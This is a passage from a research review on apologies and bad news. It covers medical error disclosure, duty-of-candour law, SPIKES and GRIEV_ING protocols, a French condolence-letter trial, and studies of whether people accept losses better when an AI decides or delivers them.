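McMichael and colleagues attribute the difference between surgeons and other doctors to what patients already suspect. If a patient develops sepsis just after a surgeon removes her gallbladder, she will probably wonder about the operation whatever the surgeon says. If she develops it after ten years with the same family doctor, she may suspect nothing until the doctor says sorry. She can't use the apology in court, but it may prompt her to look for evidence she can use. According to Advisory Board (2019), a healthcare research firm, the researchers also think an apology from a doctor who can't fully explain the error may seem insincere and make the patient angrier.

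This explanation is plausible, though it can't be confirmed from the records. Lower payments also aren't always good, since a patient may accept less than her injury deserved because the doctor seemed sorry. Similarly, a warm letter could harm the woman in the home-care case if it persuaded her not to appeal against a cut that was wrong.

### Full, partial and absent apologies

Experimenters can vary the apology, which researchers studying laws cannot do. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked people to imagine that someone had injured them and then offered to settle. Some read a full apology that accepted responsibility, some read a partial apology that offered only sympathy, and others read none. According to *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice*, full apologies were more likely than partial ones to reduce anger, bring forgiveness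 or repair the relationship. People also thought someone who apologised fully was more moral and would be more careful in future.

The same review, citing a 2006 study by Mazor and colleagues, adds that a partial apology can sometimes do worse than none. One of its examples may help explain why. A patient gets an infection after an operation, and his surgeon says he is sorry about it. The patient can take this as kindness if he knows that nobody made a mistake, but otherwise he may wonder whether the surgeon is hiding one. "I'm sorry about your evening visits" could also make the woman suspect a hidden mistake, even if the agency had decided her case correctly.

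Doctors may not realise when they are giving only a partial apology, one that expresses sympathy without admitting an error. Dahan, Ducard and Caeymaex (2017), in *Apology in cases of medical error disclosure*, interviewed seven doctors in a French neonatal unit. All seven felt that "I'm very sorry" was an apology in itself, and only one had used a more formal phrase such as "I present my apologies". But they seldom made clear what they were sorry for, so most of their apologies were partial. Seven doctors in one unit can't represent the profession, but the word "sorry" is itself ambiguous, since it can express either sympathy or an admission of fault.

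### Does an apology stop people from suing?

The most direct recent test found no such effect. In *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits*, Arbel-Groissman, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) collected 3,815 Reddit posts about disappointing medical care. They treated a later post about the same event in a legal forum as a sign that the writer was thinking of suing, and found 55 such cases. The wording of the original post predicted these cases fairly well. However, few writers mentioned an apology, so the posts alone provide little evidence about what apologies do.

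The team therefore rewrote ten of the cases so that the patient was the writer's mother or father, and used them in two experiments. They either added nothing further to a case or added one sentence in which the caregiver expressed remorse, admitted responsibility or offered to repair the situation. In the first experiment, 395 Americans each read four cases and rated how likely they would be to sue. In the second, 720 others compared pairs of cases and chose the one they would be more likely to sue over.

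People were much more willing to sue when they thought the physical and emotional damage was greater. In both experiments, none of the three apologies made a significant difference compared with no apology. When the researchers examined the ten cases separately, an apology was significantly linked to the intention to sue in only one, a diagnostic error that caused permanent damage. With ten cases, one such result could easily be due to chance.

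This doesn't necessarily contradict Robbennolt. Her participants had a settlement offer to consider, while these participants had only one sentence from a doctor. An apology might make a reasonable offer easier to accept but do little for someone who has no offer.

Arbel-Groissman and colleagues tested single sentences on people who had not been harmed. They warn against concluding that apologies never help, because a real apology can include tone of voice, gestures and later action. The study's design is a serious limitation for a doctor deciding whether to visit a patient's bedside, but it matters less for a letter from an AI, which can offer only text unless the organisation behind it does more.

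### Whose feelings the apology is about

Shannon and colleagues studied what clinicians say when they disclose an error. In 49 simulations, a doctor and a nurse told an actress playing a patient about either the insulin overdose or a tissue sample that staff had lost before anyone could test it for cancer. The teams apologized 154 times, or about three times per conversation. Two teams never apologized, and two apologized nine times.

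In 94 per cent of the conversations, a clinician apologised while responding to the patient's distress. After one patient exclaimed at the size of the mistake, the nurse told her, "You have every right to be upset", and said how sorry she was. In 41 per cent, a clinician apologised while describing their own feelings. One surgeon said, "I feel horrible. I've had this very sleepless night."

Shannon and colleagues think the surgeon's kind of apology can suggest that the clinician mainly regrets their own discomfort, and they recommend training clinicians to focus on the patient's feelings. This is their interpretation, because they analysed recordings and did not test how patients responded to each kind of apology. If they are right, an AI that describes its own distress makes the same mistake with less excuse, since a surgeon may really have been distressed.

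An acknowledgement of harm can do much of what the nurse did. "You will be alone at bedtime, and that may be frightening" is about the woman, without any claim about the writer. But the nurse was also in the room, and some clinicians took the patient's hand or touched her shoulder, so the study can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of having someone there.

### England's duty of candour

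Since 2014, England has required health and social care providers regulated by the Care Quality Commission to be open with patients about safety incidents that meet a legal threshold, and to apologise. This requirement is known as the statutory duty of candour. Regulators of doctors, nurses and several other health professions also require candour from individual practitioners.

National guidance tells NHS staff that saying sorry is not an admission of liability, but many seem unconvinced. Assame, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *How does law and policy support providers of NHS healthcare in England*, reviewed 121 laws, policies and publications. They conclude that the law requires staff to be open but also discourages it, because it doesn't protect them from disciplinary action if they are open, and because a patient who sues for negligence has to prove that somebody fell below a professional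 standard. They also think a hospital's culture can matter more than the law.

Critics of compulsory apologies argue that they are hollow, because the patient can't tell whether the hospital is sorry or merely obeying the law. Arbel-Groissman and colleagues cite research by Risen and Gilovich which found that it matters whether an apology is spontaneous or coerced. They also suggest that apologies may have lost some of their meaning as they have become more common. A similar objection applies to an AI that apologises because a company has instructed it to. Smith's list of twelve features of an apology includes the right intentions, which neither a statute nor an instruction can guarantee.

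But the criticism applies to only part of the duty. If the law forces a hospital to tell a patient that a nurse gave her ten times the prescribed dose, she still learns what happened. Being required by law makes an expression of remorse less credible, because remorse is supposed to come from the speaker. It reduces the credibility of a factual statement much less, because the patient can check the facts against her records. So there is a stronger case for requiring an AI to disclose errors than for requiring it to sound sorry.

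### What carries over to an AI

None of these studies involved an AI. The hospital programmes also combined facts, apologies, repair and money, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. Still, the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others, and some would be easier for an AI to supply.

Giving people the facts is the practice that transfers best from medicine to AI. Almost everyone in Mazor's survey wanted the facts, and sympathy seems most likely to backfire when patients lack them. Software could even improve on hospitals here, because once the agency learned that its system had ignored the woman's diabetes, it could search for everyone else with diabetes whose hours the system had set and write to them before they complained. The agency should first have someone confirm the cause, as a hospital investigates an overdose instead of relying on the nurse's first guess, because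 a system that had missed her diabetes could easily misreport why.

Accepting responsibility also seems to matter, judging by Robbennolt's results for full apologies, although a single sentence accepting it had no detectable effect on the intention to sue. In her experiments the apology came from the person who caused the injury. An AI could write that the agency accepts responsibility, if the agency has decided to do so, but these studies don't show whether people respond as well when a machine passes on that message.

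The AI can tell the woman that her 20 hours will resume on Monday and that the agency will pay for the help she had to buy in the meantime, but the agency has to do both. The evidence from hospitals comes from programmes that carried out such promises, so it gives no reason to think that the AI's wording would work if the agency didn't keep its promises.

The evidence is weakest for expressing feeling. A sentence of remorse made no detectable difference in the 2025 experiments, and sympathy without accepting responsibility did poorly in the earlier ones. But patients are more likely to sue doctors who seem insensitive, and nine in ten people in Mazor's survey wanted to hear about an error in person. They may be responding to a human being taking the trouble to face them. An AI can't reproduce this by copying what that person would say, so after a serious error the agency has a reason to have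 someone visit the woman as well as sending a letter.

Far less of this research applies to a justified loss, because most of it is about errors. The closest example is the infected patient, who could accept his surgeon's sympathy as kindness because he already knew that nobody had made a mistake. If the woman's hours were cut correctly, the letter should show her the assessment and how it led to 12 hours before offering sympathy. Otherwise she may reasonably wonder what the agency is sorry for.

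## What helps people who are being told of a death or another grave loss?

Doctors often have to give people terrible news when nobody has made a mistake, such as that a cancer has spread or that a husband has died despite good treatment. These cases are closer to a justified loss than medical errors are, although the doctor did not choose the outcome.

### SPIKES and GRIEV_ING

*SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000) gives cancer doctors six steps for breaking bad news, meaning any information that seriously worsens a person's view of their future.

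1. **Setting.** The doctor finds a private place, sits down, silences the pager and lets the patient choose who else is there.
2. **Perception.** The doctor asks what the patient already understands, for example why they think they had the scan.
3. **Invitation.** The doctor asks how much the patient wants to know. Some patients don't want details, and the doctor can offer to answer questions later or talk to a relative.
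4. **Knowledge.** The doctor warns that bad news is coming, then gives it in small pieces and plain words ("spread", not "metastasized"), checking that the patient follows.
5. **Emotions.** The doctor watches for a reaction, works out what the patient is feeling and why, allows some time, and then says something that connects the feeling to its cause.
6. **Strategy and summary.** If the patient is ready, they plan what to do next.

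In their example of the fifth step, a patient cries when she hears that her tumour has grown. The doctor moves his chair closer, offers a tissue and waits before he says, "I know that this isn't what you wanted to hear." When the team surveyed cancer doctors at a 1998 conference, 52 per cent expected the fifth step to be the hardest.

Buckman told CancerNetwork that the aim was to separate the messenger from the message, so that the messenger could still support the patient. This is harder when the messenger also made the decision, as would be the case if an AI set the woman's hours and then wrote to her.

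GRIEV_ING is for emergency doctors, who may have to tell strangers about a sudden death. *Delivering the News With Compassion* (Hobgood, 2005), a trainer's manual, explains each part of the name.

| Part | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| Gather | Makes sure that the important relatives are present |
| Resources | Calls a chaplain, friends, an interpreter or other support |
| Identify | Gives their own name and role, names the patient, finds out what the family knows and warns of bad news |
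| Educate | Explains what happened, starting from where the family's own account ended |
| Verify | Uses the word "dead" or "died", never "passed away" |
| _ (space) | Stops talking and lets the family react |
| Inquire | Asks for questions and answers all of them |
| Nuts and bolts | Deals with organ donation, the funeral, belongings and viewing the body |
| Give | Leaves contact details and always returns the family's call |

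Trainers score doctors on a 27-item checklist, which includes naming the patient, explaining the cause of death and pausing. No item requires the doctor to express sorrow.

A letter can follow part of this advice. The agency's system could write that the woman's evening visits "will stop" instead of calling the cut an "adjustment". It could also explain how the assessment led to the cut and give the name and number of someone who will return her call. In a letter, though, the system can't wait for her to react before giving the details.

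### Does the training help the people who hear the news?

Most evaluations measure effects on doctors rather than patients. Baile and colleagues found that workshops made cancer specialists more confident. But they acknowledged that the SPIKES protocol was not based entirely on empirical data and that they did not yet know whether patients would find it useful.

The evidence for GRIEV_ING is slightly better because it includes observed behaviour. In *The educational intervention "GRIEV_ING" improves the death notification skills of residents* (2005), 20 trainee doctors attended a two-hour session and practised on actors playing relatives. Their confidence and competence scores rose and were still higher three months later. The actors' ratings of how well the doctors related to them were high from the start and did not change. The study had no untrained comparison group. In *Breaking Bad News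 in the Emergency Department* (2022), Siraco, Bitter and Chen tried a similar course with 13 trainees and measured only confidence.

J. Randall Curtis and colleagues ran a randomised trial that used simulated conversations about serious illness to train junior doctors and nurse practitioners. In *Medical Residents and Nurse Practitioners*, an interview about the results, Curtis says that the trainees' skills improved, but that patients overall did not rate their communication about the end of life any better. The sickest patients did give better ratings. But patients of the trained group also had slightly more symptoms of depression, especially when their doctor was in the first year of training. Perhaps the trainees had learned to raise painful subjects but not yet how to help patients with them.

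Patients interviewed for *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists* thought the SPIKES protocol could build trust and prevent misunderstandings. Some also feared that a doctor who followed a strict protocol would seem more distant. An AI could reliably complete every step on a checklist, so for an AI this fear matters more than the popularity of such protocols among doctors.

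### "I'm sorry" and "I wish"

Some teachers of palliative care are wary of saying "I'm sorry", though the words come naturally. Quill, Arnold and Platt (2001), in *I Wish Things Were Different*, accept that the phrase is often appropriate but think that patients can easily mishear it. It can sound like pity, which puts the doctor above the patient, or like an admission of blame. If a patient has just said that she doesn't know whether she can go on, a quick "I'm sorry" may close the subject before she has explained what frightens her. And because the phrase describes the doctor's feelings, the family may end up comforting the doctor, as when relatives reply, "It's okay, doctor; you did the best you could."

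They suggest starting with a wish instead. A doctor who says "I wish we had more effective treatment for your condition" shares the patient's hope while making clear that it is unlikely to come true. "I hope we can find effective treatment" would suggest a real chance. In one of their cases, a dying man said he wanted to live until his daughter graduated from college. His doctor answered, "I wish I could promise you that". After a pause, the doctor could add how hard it must be to think of missing her future. The man and his doctor talked about his grief and then about other ways he could be present, and he recorded a video for her to play on the day.

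The three doctors base this advice on clinical experience and offer no trial of it. They also tell colleagues not to express a wish they don't feel. According to The Hospitalist's *Wish Statements Help Doctors Deliver Painful News to Patients*, Quill later warned a conference that a wish should only begin a conversation, and that a doctor who then fails to talk about the patient's feelings could cause emotional harm. A wish is therefore poorly suited to a letter that nobody follows up.

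A doctor's wish that things were different is credible because the doctor cannot cure the disease. "I wish we could keep your evening visits" would be evasive from an agency that could keep them and has decided not to. The closest medical case in *I Wish Things Were Different* still involves accidental harm, to a patient whose lung collapsed after a properly performed procedure. The doctor said he was very sorry about the complication, wished it hadn't happened and promised to work with the patient from there.

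### Which words need a speaker who feels?

These guides recommend many phrases, and they demand different things of the person who uses them.

| Phrase | What the speaker needs |
|---|---|
| "What have you been told about your medical situation so far?" | A way to use the answer |
| "I can tell you weren't expecting to hear this." | Evidence of the listener's reaction |
| "I see that it is difficult to accept the loss of your mother." | Evidence of the listener's reaction |
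| "Many other patients have had a similar experience." | Knowledge of other patients |
| "I will work with you to find a way through this." | The power to keep the promise |
| "I am sorry for your loss." | Sorrow |
| "I wish I had better news to give you." | A wish that things were otherwise |
| "This is very difficult for me also." | Distress of the speaker's own |

Hobgood makes nearly the same distinction. Her slides separate phrases that express the doctor's feelings, such as "I am sorry for your loss", from phrases that acknowledge the family's feelings. She also divides empathic communication into understanding what someone feels and showing them that you have understood. A doctor could do both without feeling anything in particular at the time.

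An AI could therefore use the first five phrases honestly in the right circumstances. "I can see how upsetting this is" would be a guess in a decision letter, because the system writes it before the woman opens the envelope. The system can still state in the letter what she will lose, since that doesn't depend on knowing her reaction. In a chat, after she has typed that she is afraid of falling at night, it could truthfully acknowledge that fear.

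Attention from a machine may also mean less to the person hearing the news. One cancer patient in the training study wanted the doctor to signal that he was "with you and your problems and nowhere else". A doctor who sits down with a patient for 20 minutes has less time for other patients, whereas software that can hold thousands of conversations at once takes very little time away from anyone else, however accurately it responds.

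### The French condolence letters

*Impact of the condolence letter on the experience of bereaved families* (Kentish-Barnes, Chevret and Azoulay, 2016) describes relatives of intensive care patients who had daily contact with staff until the patient died and then felt abandoned. "They sort of drop you", one said. The researchers thought a condolence letter might help, and they planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 60 to 42 per cent in the share of relatives with symptoms of anxiety and depression.

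*Effect of a condolence letter on grief symptoms among relatives of patients* (Kentish-Barnes, Chevret and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in 22 French intensive care units with 242 relatives, one for each patient who had died. The trial randomly assigned 123 relatives to receive a letter and 119 to receive none. The doctor and nurse who had been in charge wrote each letter by hand within three days of the death, and the hospital posted it on day 15. In it they named the person who had died, shared a personal impression of them, recognised what the relative had done, offered help, gave a telephone number and expressed sympathy. The consent form did not mention letters, and the interviewers who later telephoned the relatives did not know who had received one.

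| Outcome | Letter | No letter | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median anxiety and depression score, 1 month | 16 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Symptoms of depression, 1 month | 56.0% | 42.4% | 0.05 |
| Median anxiety and depression score, 6 months | 13 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Symptoms of depression, 6 months | 36.6% | 24.7% | 0.05 |
| Post-traumatic symptoms, 6 months | 52.4% | 37.1% | 0.03 |
| High risk of complicated grief, 6 months | 37.6% | 27.0% | 0.11 |

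Higher scores are worse. Complicated grief is grief that stays severe and disabling. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the letters had no effect. There was no clear difference between the groups in the main outcome, the score at one month. At six months, relatives who had received a letter did worse on every measure, although the difference in complicated grief could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for other factors, such as whether the relative was the patient's spouse, the odds of a high anxiety and depression score were about twice as high with a letter (odds ratio 2.17, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.02 to 4.76).

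Yet the relatives seemed to like the letters. Fifty of the 123 thanked the clinician for writing, and nobody complained. So an organisation that judges its messages by thanks and satisfaction scores could miss harm that appears months later.

Kentish-Barnes and colleagues suggest several explanations. The letter may have brought back a time when the relatives felt helpless, or weakened a denial that was still protecting them. It may have come at the wrong moment, two weeks after the death. Some relatives may have expected further support and felt let down when none came. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not assess how the relatives were coping when the letter arrived.

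The evidence of harm is also weaker than the table may suggest. It comes from secondary outcomes, and when researchers test many outcomes, some will differ by chance. A standard chi-square test on the published counts for depression at six months gives a P value nearer 0.08 than 0.05. All the units were in France and had a special interest in caring for families, so a letter might do more where families get less attention. Moss, Wollny and colleagues (2021), in *Bereavement interventions to support informal caregivers in the intensive care unit*, rated the trial at high risk of bias because participants and researchers were not blinded and more than a fifth of the relatives were missing by six months. They found only two other randomised trials of support after a death in intensive care, and neither showed a clear benefit.

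The trial also didn't compare a warm letter with a plain one. The relatives who got no letter already knew about the death, but the woman has to get some notice that her visits are ending. So the trial doesn't show that sympathy would make her notice worse. It does make it hard to assume that sympathy would help, since even personal letters from people who had cared for the patient didn't help. An AI imitating such a letter would lack that history.

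The French team later had more success with a different approach. Doctors and nurses met relatives before the death, supported them in the patient's room and met them again afterwards. Chen, a critical-care physician who reviewed the trial, describes the support as collaborative and repeated. *Three-step support strategy reduces prolonged grief in relatives after death* (Willis and Guo, 2022) reports that relatives who received this support had less severe grief six months later, and fewer symptoms of anxiety and post-traumatic stress.

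### Forty seconds of compassion

A few compassionate words can help in the short term. Fogarty and colleagues (1999), in *Can 40 Seconds of Compassion Reduce Patient Anxiety?*, showed 210 women a video of a doctor discussing treatment with a patient whose breast cancer had spread. Of these women, 123 had survived breast cancer and 87 had never had cancer. About half saw a version with two short added passages, in which the doctor acknowledged that the experience was tough and told the patient, "I am here with you." These women were less anxious afterwards and thought the doctor warmer and more caring. They did not choose different treatments, and neither group remembered much of the medical information.

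The two studies don't contradict each other. Fogarty's team measured viewers' anxiety right after they watched somebody else's consultation, while the French team followed bereaved people for six months. The messages also had different aims. The doctor in the video promised to stay with the patient through what came next, while the French guide for writing the letters listed ending the relationship as one of the letters' purposes.

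The doctor says very little about their own feelings in the 40 seconds. Most of the added words acknowledge the patient's difficulty, invite her to interrupt if she is confused, or promise that someone will be with her. An AI could write the first two, but it shouldn't make the promise unless the agency has arranged for someone to keep it.

### A message after a shooting and a doctor on a screen

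In February 2023, three days after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, the diversity office of Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students about the importance of community and caring for one another. The office credited the text to ChatGPT in a line at the bottom. The Vanderbilt Hustler, the student newspaper, quoted one student who saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness because staff couldn't be bothered to reflect on it themselves. An associate dean apologised and called the use of ChatGPT poor judgment.

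A condolence message is supposed to show that somebody stopped to think about the dead and the people who mourn them. The students' main objection was that the email showed nobody had thought for long, not that it was cold or badly written. People don't expect the same thought from a notice about home-care hours, since few imagine that an official wrote it from scratch. But if the agency added a paragraph of heartfelt sympathy, the notice would invite the same complaint.

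The second case did not involve an AI. In March 2019, Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, was in a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, with his granddaughter beside him. A machine with a screen rolled into the room, and a doctor on a video link told him that his lungs were failing and that he would probably not get home. He was hard of hearing, so his granddaughter had to repeat the news. He died two days later. His family said that someone should have come to tell him in person. Kaiser replied that the video visit followed earlier in-person conversations with doctors and did not deliver the first diagnosis, but said it regretted falling short of the family's expectations.

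Here a human doctor chose the words and may have felt real sorrow. The family missed having a person in the room, and the conversation also failed at the practical first step of SPIKES, making sure that the patient can take part. Better wording would not have solved either problem.

### AI in medical bad news

Software already delivers bad news in medicine. McCollom and Tsang (2026) point out in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES* that electronic records can release test results to patients automatically, so some people learn of a serious finding before they have spoken to their cancer doctor. They recommend asking patients in advance how they want to receive test results, and helping anxious patients choose someone else to see the results first. An agency could likewise ask the woman at her assessment whether she wants to hear the outcome by letter, by telephone or from a visitor.

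They see a use for AI in training, where doctors can practise on simulated patients, but they call the human connection in these conversations irreplaceable. This is their judgement as clinicians, and they do not compare patients who heard bad news from a person with patients who heard it from a machine.

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the wording. More than 1,400 members of a patient advisory group at Duke University's health system were surveyed about replies to patients' messages, including one about a possible cancer on a scan. They slightly preferred the AI-drafted replies, though they were a little less satisfied when told that AI was the author. But they were imagining the situation, not receiving the news themselves.

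## Do people take a loss better when a machine decides it?

When software makes a decision as well as announcing it, people's reactions depend partly on what they believe about machines, for example that a machine cannot be greedy or make an exception. Studies comparing human and machine deciders have produced results that seem to conflict. Older research on bad news at work provides a baseline by showing how much explanation and respect can matter when one person imposes a loss on another.

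### How people take a loss from another person

People can lose out from a decision and still think it fair. Psychologists distinguish several judgements people make about a decision's fairness. The woman whose home help fell from 20 hours to 12 might ask whether people with similar needs get similar hours, which is a question of distributive justice. She might also ask whether the agency followed a consistent and impartial process, which is a question of procedural justice. Interactional justice concerns how the agency treated her. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) defines it as receiving an adequate explanation and respectful treatment.

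This kind of treatment may affect what people do as well as how they feel. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied a US manufacturer that had lost two large contracts. The company cut everyone's pay at two plants by 15 per cent for ten weeks instead of laying anyone off. Pay stayed the same at a third plant, which did not depend on the contracts.

Greenberg chose at random which of the two plants would get a full explanation. At that plant, the company president met the workers for about 90 minutes. He showed them cash-flow charts, explained why the cut would be temporary and said "it really hurts me to do this". He spent about an hour answering questions and expressed regret with each answer. At the other plant, a vice-president spoke for about 15 minutes. He mentioned the lost contracts but didn't apologize, and said he would take one or two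 questions before he had to catch a plane.

To estimate theft, Greenberg used the company's weekly figures for tools, supplies and other stock that had gone missing for no known reason.

| During the ten weeks | Full explanation | Brief explanation | No pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing stock | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Average rating of own pay as fair (20 to 90) | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |

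Workers who heard the full explanation felt almost as fairly paid as those whose pay wasn't cut. But more stock went missing at their plant than at the plant with no pay cut, so the explanation seems to have reduced their resentment without removing it.

Each condition had only one plant, so some other difference between the workforces could have produced these results. Greenberg also could not tell which part of the longer meeting had helped, because the speakers differed in rank, how much they explained and how much remorse they showed. The president could also tell the workers that his own pay was falling by 15 per cent. An AI could not share the woman's loss in this way, though it could show her charts and answer her questions for as long as she liked.

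Greenberg (1993), in *Stealing in the Name of Justice*, followed this up with an experiment that paid students for a task. According to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, students who heard only a curt, uninformative explanation of the pay rate were more likely to take more than they were owed. This makes it less likely that the factory result came only from differences between the plants.

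Treatment also seems to matter when people lose their jobs. Lind and colleagues (2000), in *The winding road from employee to complainant*, interviewed 996 people whose employers had recently fired them or laid them off. The best predictors of a wrongful-termination claim were how people felt their employer had treated them at the time and how much they expected to win. The team interviewed 163 of them again four months later, and its analysis suggested that feeling badly treated had led people to make claims, rather than that deciding to sue had made them remember their dismissal as harsher than it was. The study can't show that a kinder dismissal would have prevented a claim, because employers who treat people badly may also be more likely to break the law.

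### Worse offers and refused requests

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found that when a commercial offer was worse than people expected, they were more satisfied and more likely to accept it if it came from an AI than if it came from a human. They give the example of a passenger who takes an Uber downtown and finds that the trip back will cost three times as much. When an offer was better than expected, people responded more favourably to a human.

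Garvey and colleagues explain both results by what people assume about motives. Most consumers don't think of a machine as selfish or kind, so they have less reason to resent its bad offers or feel grateful for its good ones. When a service robot had a human face and body, people saw it as having stronger intentions and gave it more credit for a good offer. By the same reasoning, people should blame a human-like machine more for a bad offer. Garvey and colleagues advise companies to make their AI agents look more or less human depending on the situation. If they are right, an agency that gave its software a first name and a chatty manner could lose some of the tolerance people show a plain machine.

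Yu, Xiong and Shen (2022), in *The rise of chatbots*, found a similar pattern in six studies of refused service requests, but they explain it differently. Customers rated the service less negatively when a chatbot refused them than when a human did, because they had not expected a chatbot to be flexible. Shen told CUHK Business School that consumers often dislike being served by robots, which they see as lacking empathy, but in these studies low expectations helped the chatbot. The advantage disappeared if customers had not yet experienced the service, or if the agent apologised with emotion.

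The two explanations lead to different predictions about what will happen as AI systems improve. If machines have an advantage because customers expect little of them, it could shrink, since a customer who has watched an AI agent rearrange a complicated booking may expect it to bend a rule too. An advantage that comes from machines seeming to have no selfish motives could last longer, unless customers start to think about the motives of the company behind the machine.

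According to Digital Journal, ten studies with more than 5,000 participants, run by Gizem Yalcin Williams of the University of Texas at Austin and her team, found no such advantage. People were happier to hear good news from a human than from an AI, but they felt the same about bad news from either. The results may differ from Garvey's partly because Williams's team was interested in how decisions make people feel about themselves, while Garvey's team measured satisfaction and willingness to buy. Someone could feel just as rejected by a machine as by a person and still be less angry with the machine. Both teams found that people respond less warmly to good news from an AI, so that result looks more secure than any difference for bad news.

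### Being judged by a machine

People reacted quite differently to machines that assess workers. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) gave each of 228 people in the United States one of four short stories about a workplace, in which either a manager or an algorithm made a decision. Each person rated how fair the decision was from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Manager | Algorithm |
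|---|---|---|
| Assigning a factory worker to check a machine part | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling in a café worker at a few hours' notice | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing job applicants for interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating a call-centre worker | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are large. Lee predicted that algorithms would seem fairer in hiring and evaluation because people would think them less biased. A few participants did say this. Many more thought an algorithm would lack intuition or miss qualities that are hard to measure, and some found the idea degrading. One wrote that the job applicant would feel "like a machine being chosen by a machine".

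However, most of these stories were not about losses. In the hiring story, an algorithm reviews Alex's application, but the story ends before he learns the result, so participants were reacting to a machine judging him, not to a rejection. The café story comes closest to imposing a loss, and there people mostly objected to the short notice, whoever made the decision. Lee cites a 2012 study by Shank in which people judged coercive behaviour to be more just from a computer than from a human, and suggests that an unwelcome hiring decision might therefore seem fairer if a computer delivered it.

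In *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed 19 people in a British city invented cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight, or froze their bank account. Many found the use of a computer undignified or strange. One complained that there was "no sense of negotiation", and another, whose words became the paper's title, objected to the use of statistics about other people. But some accepted a refusal when it came with an explanation of what would have changed the result, such as another £2,000 of income. One participant doubted that anyone could pass moral judgement on a computer that simply follows instructions.

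The team had left out some standard questions about respectful treatment, partly because those questions seemed too specific to humans to apply to a computer. But one participant called the system "rude" and its precise cut-offs "mean", so people may expect good manners from software even if they don't think it has a mind.

Binns and colleagues also tested different explanations online. Among 325 people who each saw one style of explanation or none, the style made little difference to how fair the decisions seemed. Another 65 people compared four styles for the same loss. They tended to think worst of explanations that cited a similar past customer, especially compared with those that described what would have changed the result. In the woman's case, this suggests that "a client like you managed on 12 hours" would do worse than "your award would be 20 hours if you needed help getting to bed".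 But a computer made every decision in the study, so the results don't show whether people would have taken the same refusals better from a human.

*Is a Chatbot More Effective?* (2026) compares humans and chatbots after something has gone wrong. In three experiments, Chinese participants imagined complaining about poor service and then rated how forgiving they felt on a seven-point scale. In a hotel story about damaged luggage, they were about equally forgiving whether a human or a chatbot handled the complaint (4.39 against 4.32). When the complaint was about the staff's bad attitude, people were more forgiving if a human handled it (4.24 against 3.53).

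In the third experiment, about takeaway food, a human also scored higher than a chatbot when the restaurant had left out an item the customer had paid for (4.48 against 3.69). The human had no advantage when the restaurant had forgotten only a free item. The paper seems to contain reporting errors, including identical realism ratings and test statistics for the hotel and takeaway experiments, so its smaller differences deserve little weight. The chatbot also had a different role here, because it was responding to a loss somebody else had caused.

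### Do higher stakes explain the conflict?

People may tolerate machines in small matters, such as fares, but not in large ones, such as jobs, which would reconcile these findings. The takeaway experiment gives this some support, because people preferred a human when the failure was worse. But the "severe" failures there were a missing dish or a rude reply, which are much less serious than losing help at bedtime.

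Other results fit the idea less well. A café worker's shifts affect their income and family life, yet Lee's participants thought the algorithm was about as fair as the manager. Lee also describes an earlier laboratory study with Baykal, in which people thought an algorithm divided up a real task less fairly than a human did. The stakes in that study were presumably low.

The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of stakes. Garvey's and Yu's teams looked at reactions to bad results, while most of Lee's participants did not know the result. Binns and colleagues did not include a human decider for comparison. None of them tested a decision about someone's care or liberty, and the frozen bank account was probably the closest. We can't safely infer how people would take a cut in home care or a refusal of parole from how they react to a taxi fare.

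Whether the decision passes judgement on the person may matter more. A passenger who gets a high fare needn't take it personally, but a worker whom an algorithm rates badly has more reason to. This is a guess, though it would fit Lee's results for hiring and evaluation, and the finding that people want a human to respond when staff have slighted them. Researchers could test it by having either a human or a machine refuse people the same promotion, sometimes because of their length of service and sometimes because of an assessment of their character.

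The woman's case involves both a calculation and a judgement. Turning her assessment into a number of hours is arithmetic, and she might trust a machine with that. Whether she can safely get to bed alone is a judgement about her body and abilities, and she could reasonably want a person to watch her try before anyone decides.

### Why easy acceptance can be a bad sign

Garvey and colleagues recommend that companies use AI to deliver bad news such as price rises, cancellations, rejections and product defects. A company that keeps its human staff could still use an AI just for some of this news. But they also ask whether it is right to use AI to overcome people's resistance to poor offers. Garvey told the University of Kentucky that the research began with the question of whether people have a "blind spot" that leads them to accept offers from an AI that they would refuse from a human.

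If people do have this blind spot, they may be thinking about the wrong party's motives. The software that triples a fare doesn't profit from it, but the company does, and the company decided what the software should aim for. A passenger may be right that the machine isn't greedy and still be wrong to conclude that greed played no part in the price. In the same way, the woman could trust her letter because software has no interest in saving money, although the agency may have a strong one. (An organisation could exploit this mistake to avoid blame.)

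A different risk is that someone who assumes a chatbot cannot make exceptions may not ask for one. If the agency's system has overlooked the woman's diabetes, she needs to object, but she might not if she believes the computer's answer is final. The Arkansas error came to light only because people sued, and they might not have sued if hearing the decision from a machine had left them calmer.

Resistance is not always useful, though. Stealing from the manufacturer in Greenberg's study did not bring back the lost contracts, and the workers who resigned gave up their jobs over a pay cut due to end within ten weeks. If a loss is justified and the reasons given for it are true, helping someone accept it can spare them anger and a hopeless appeal.

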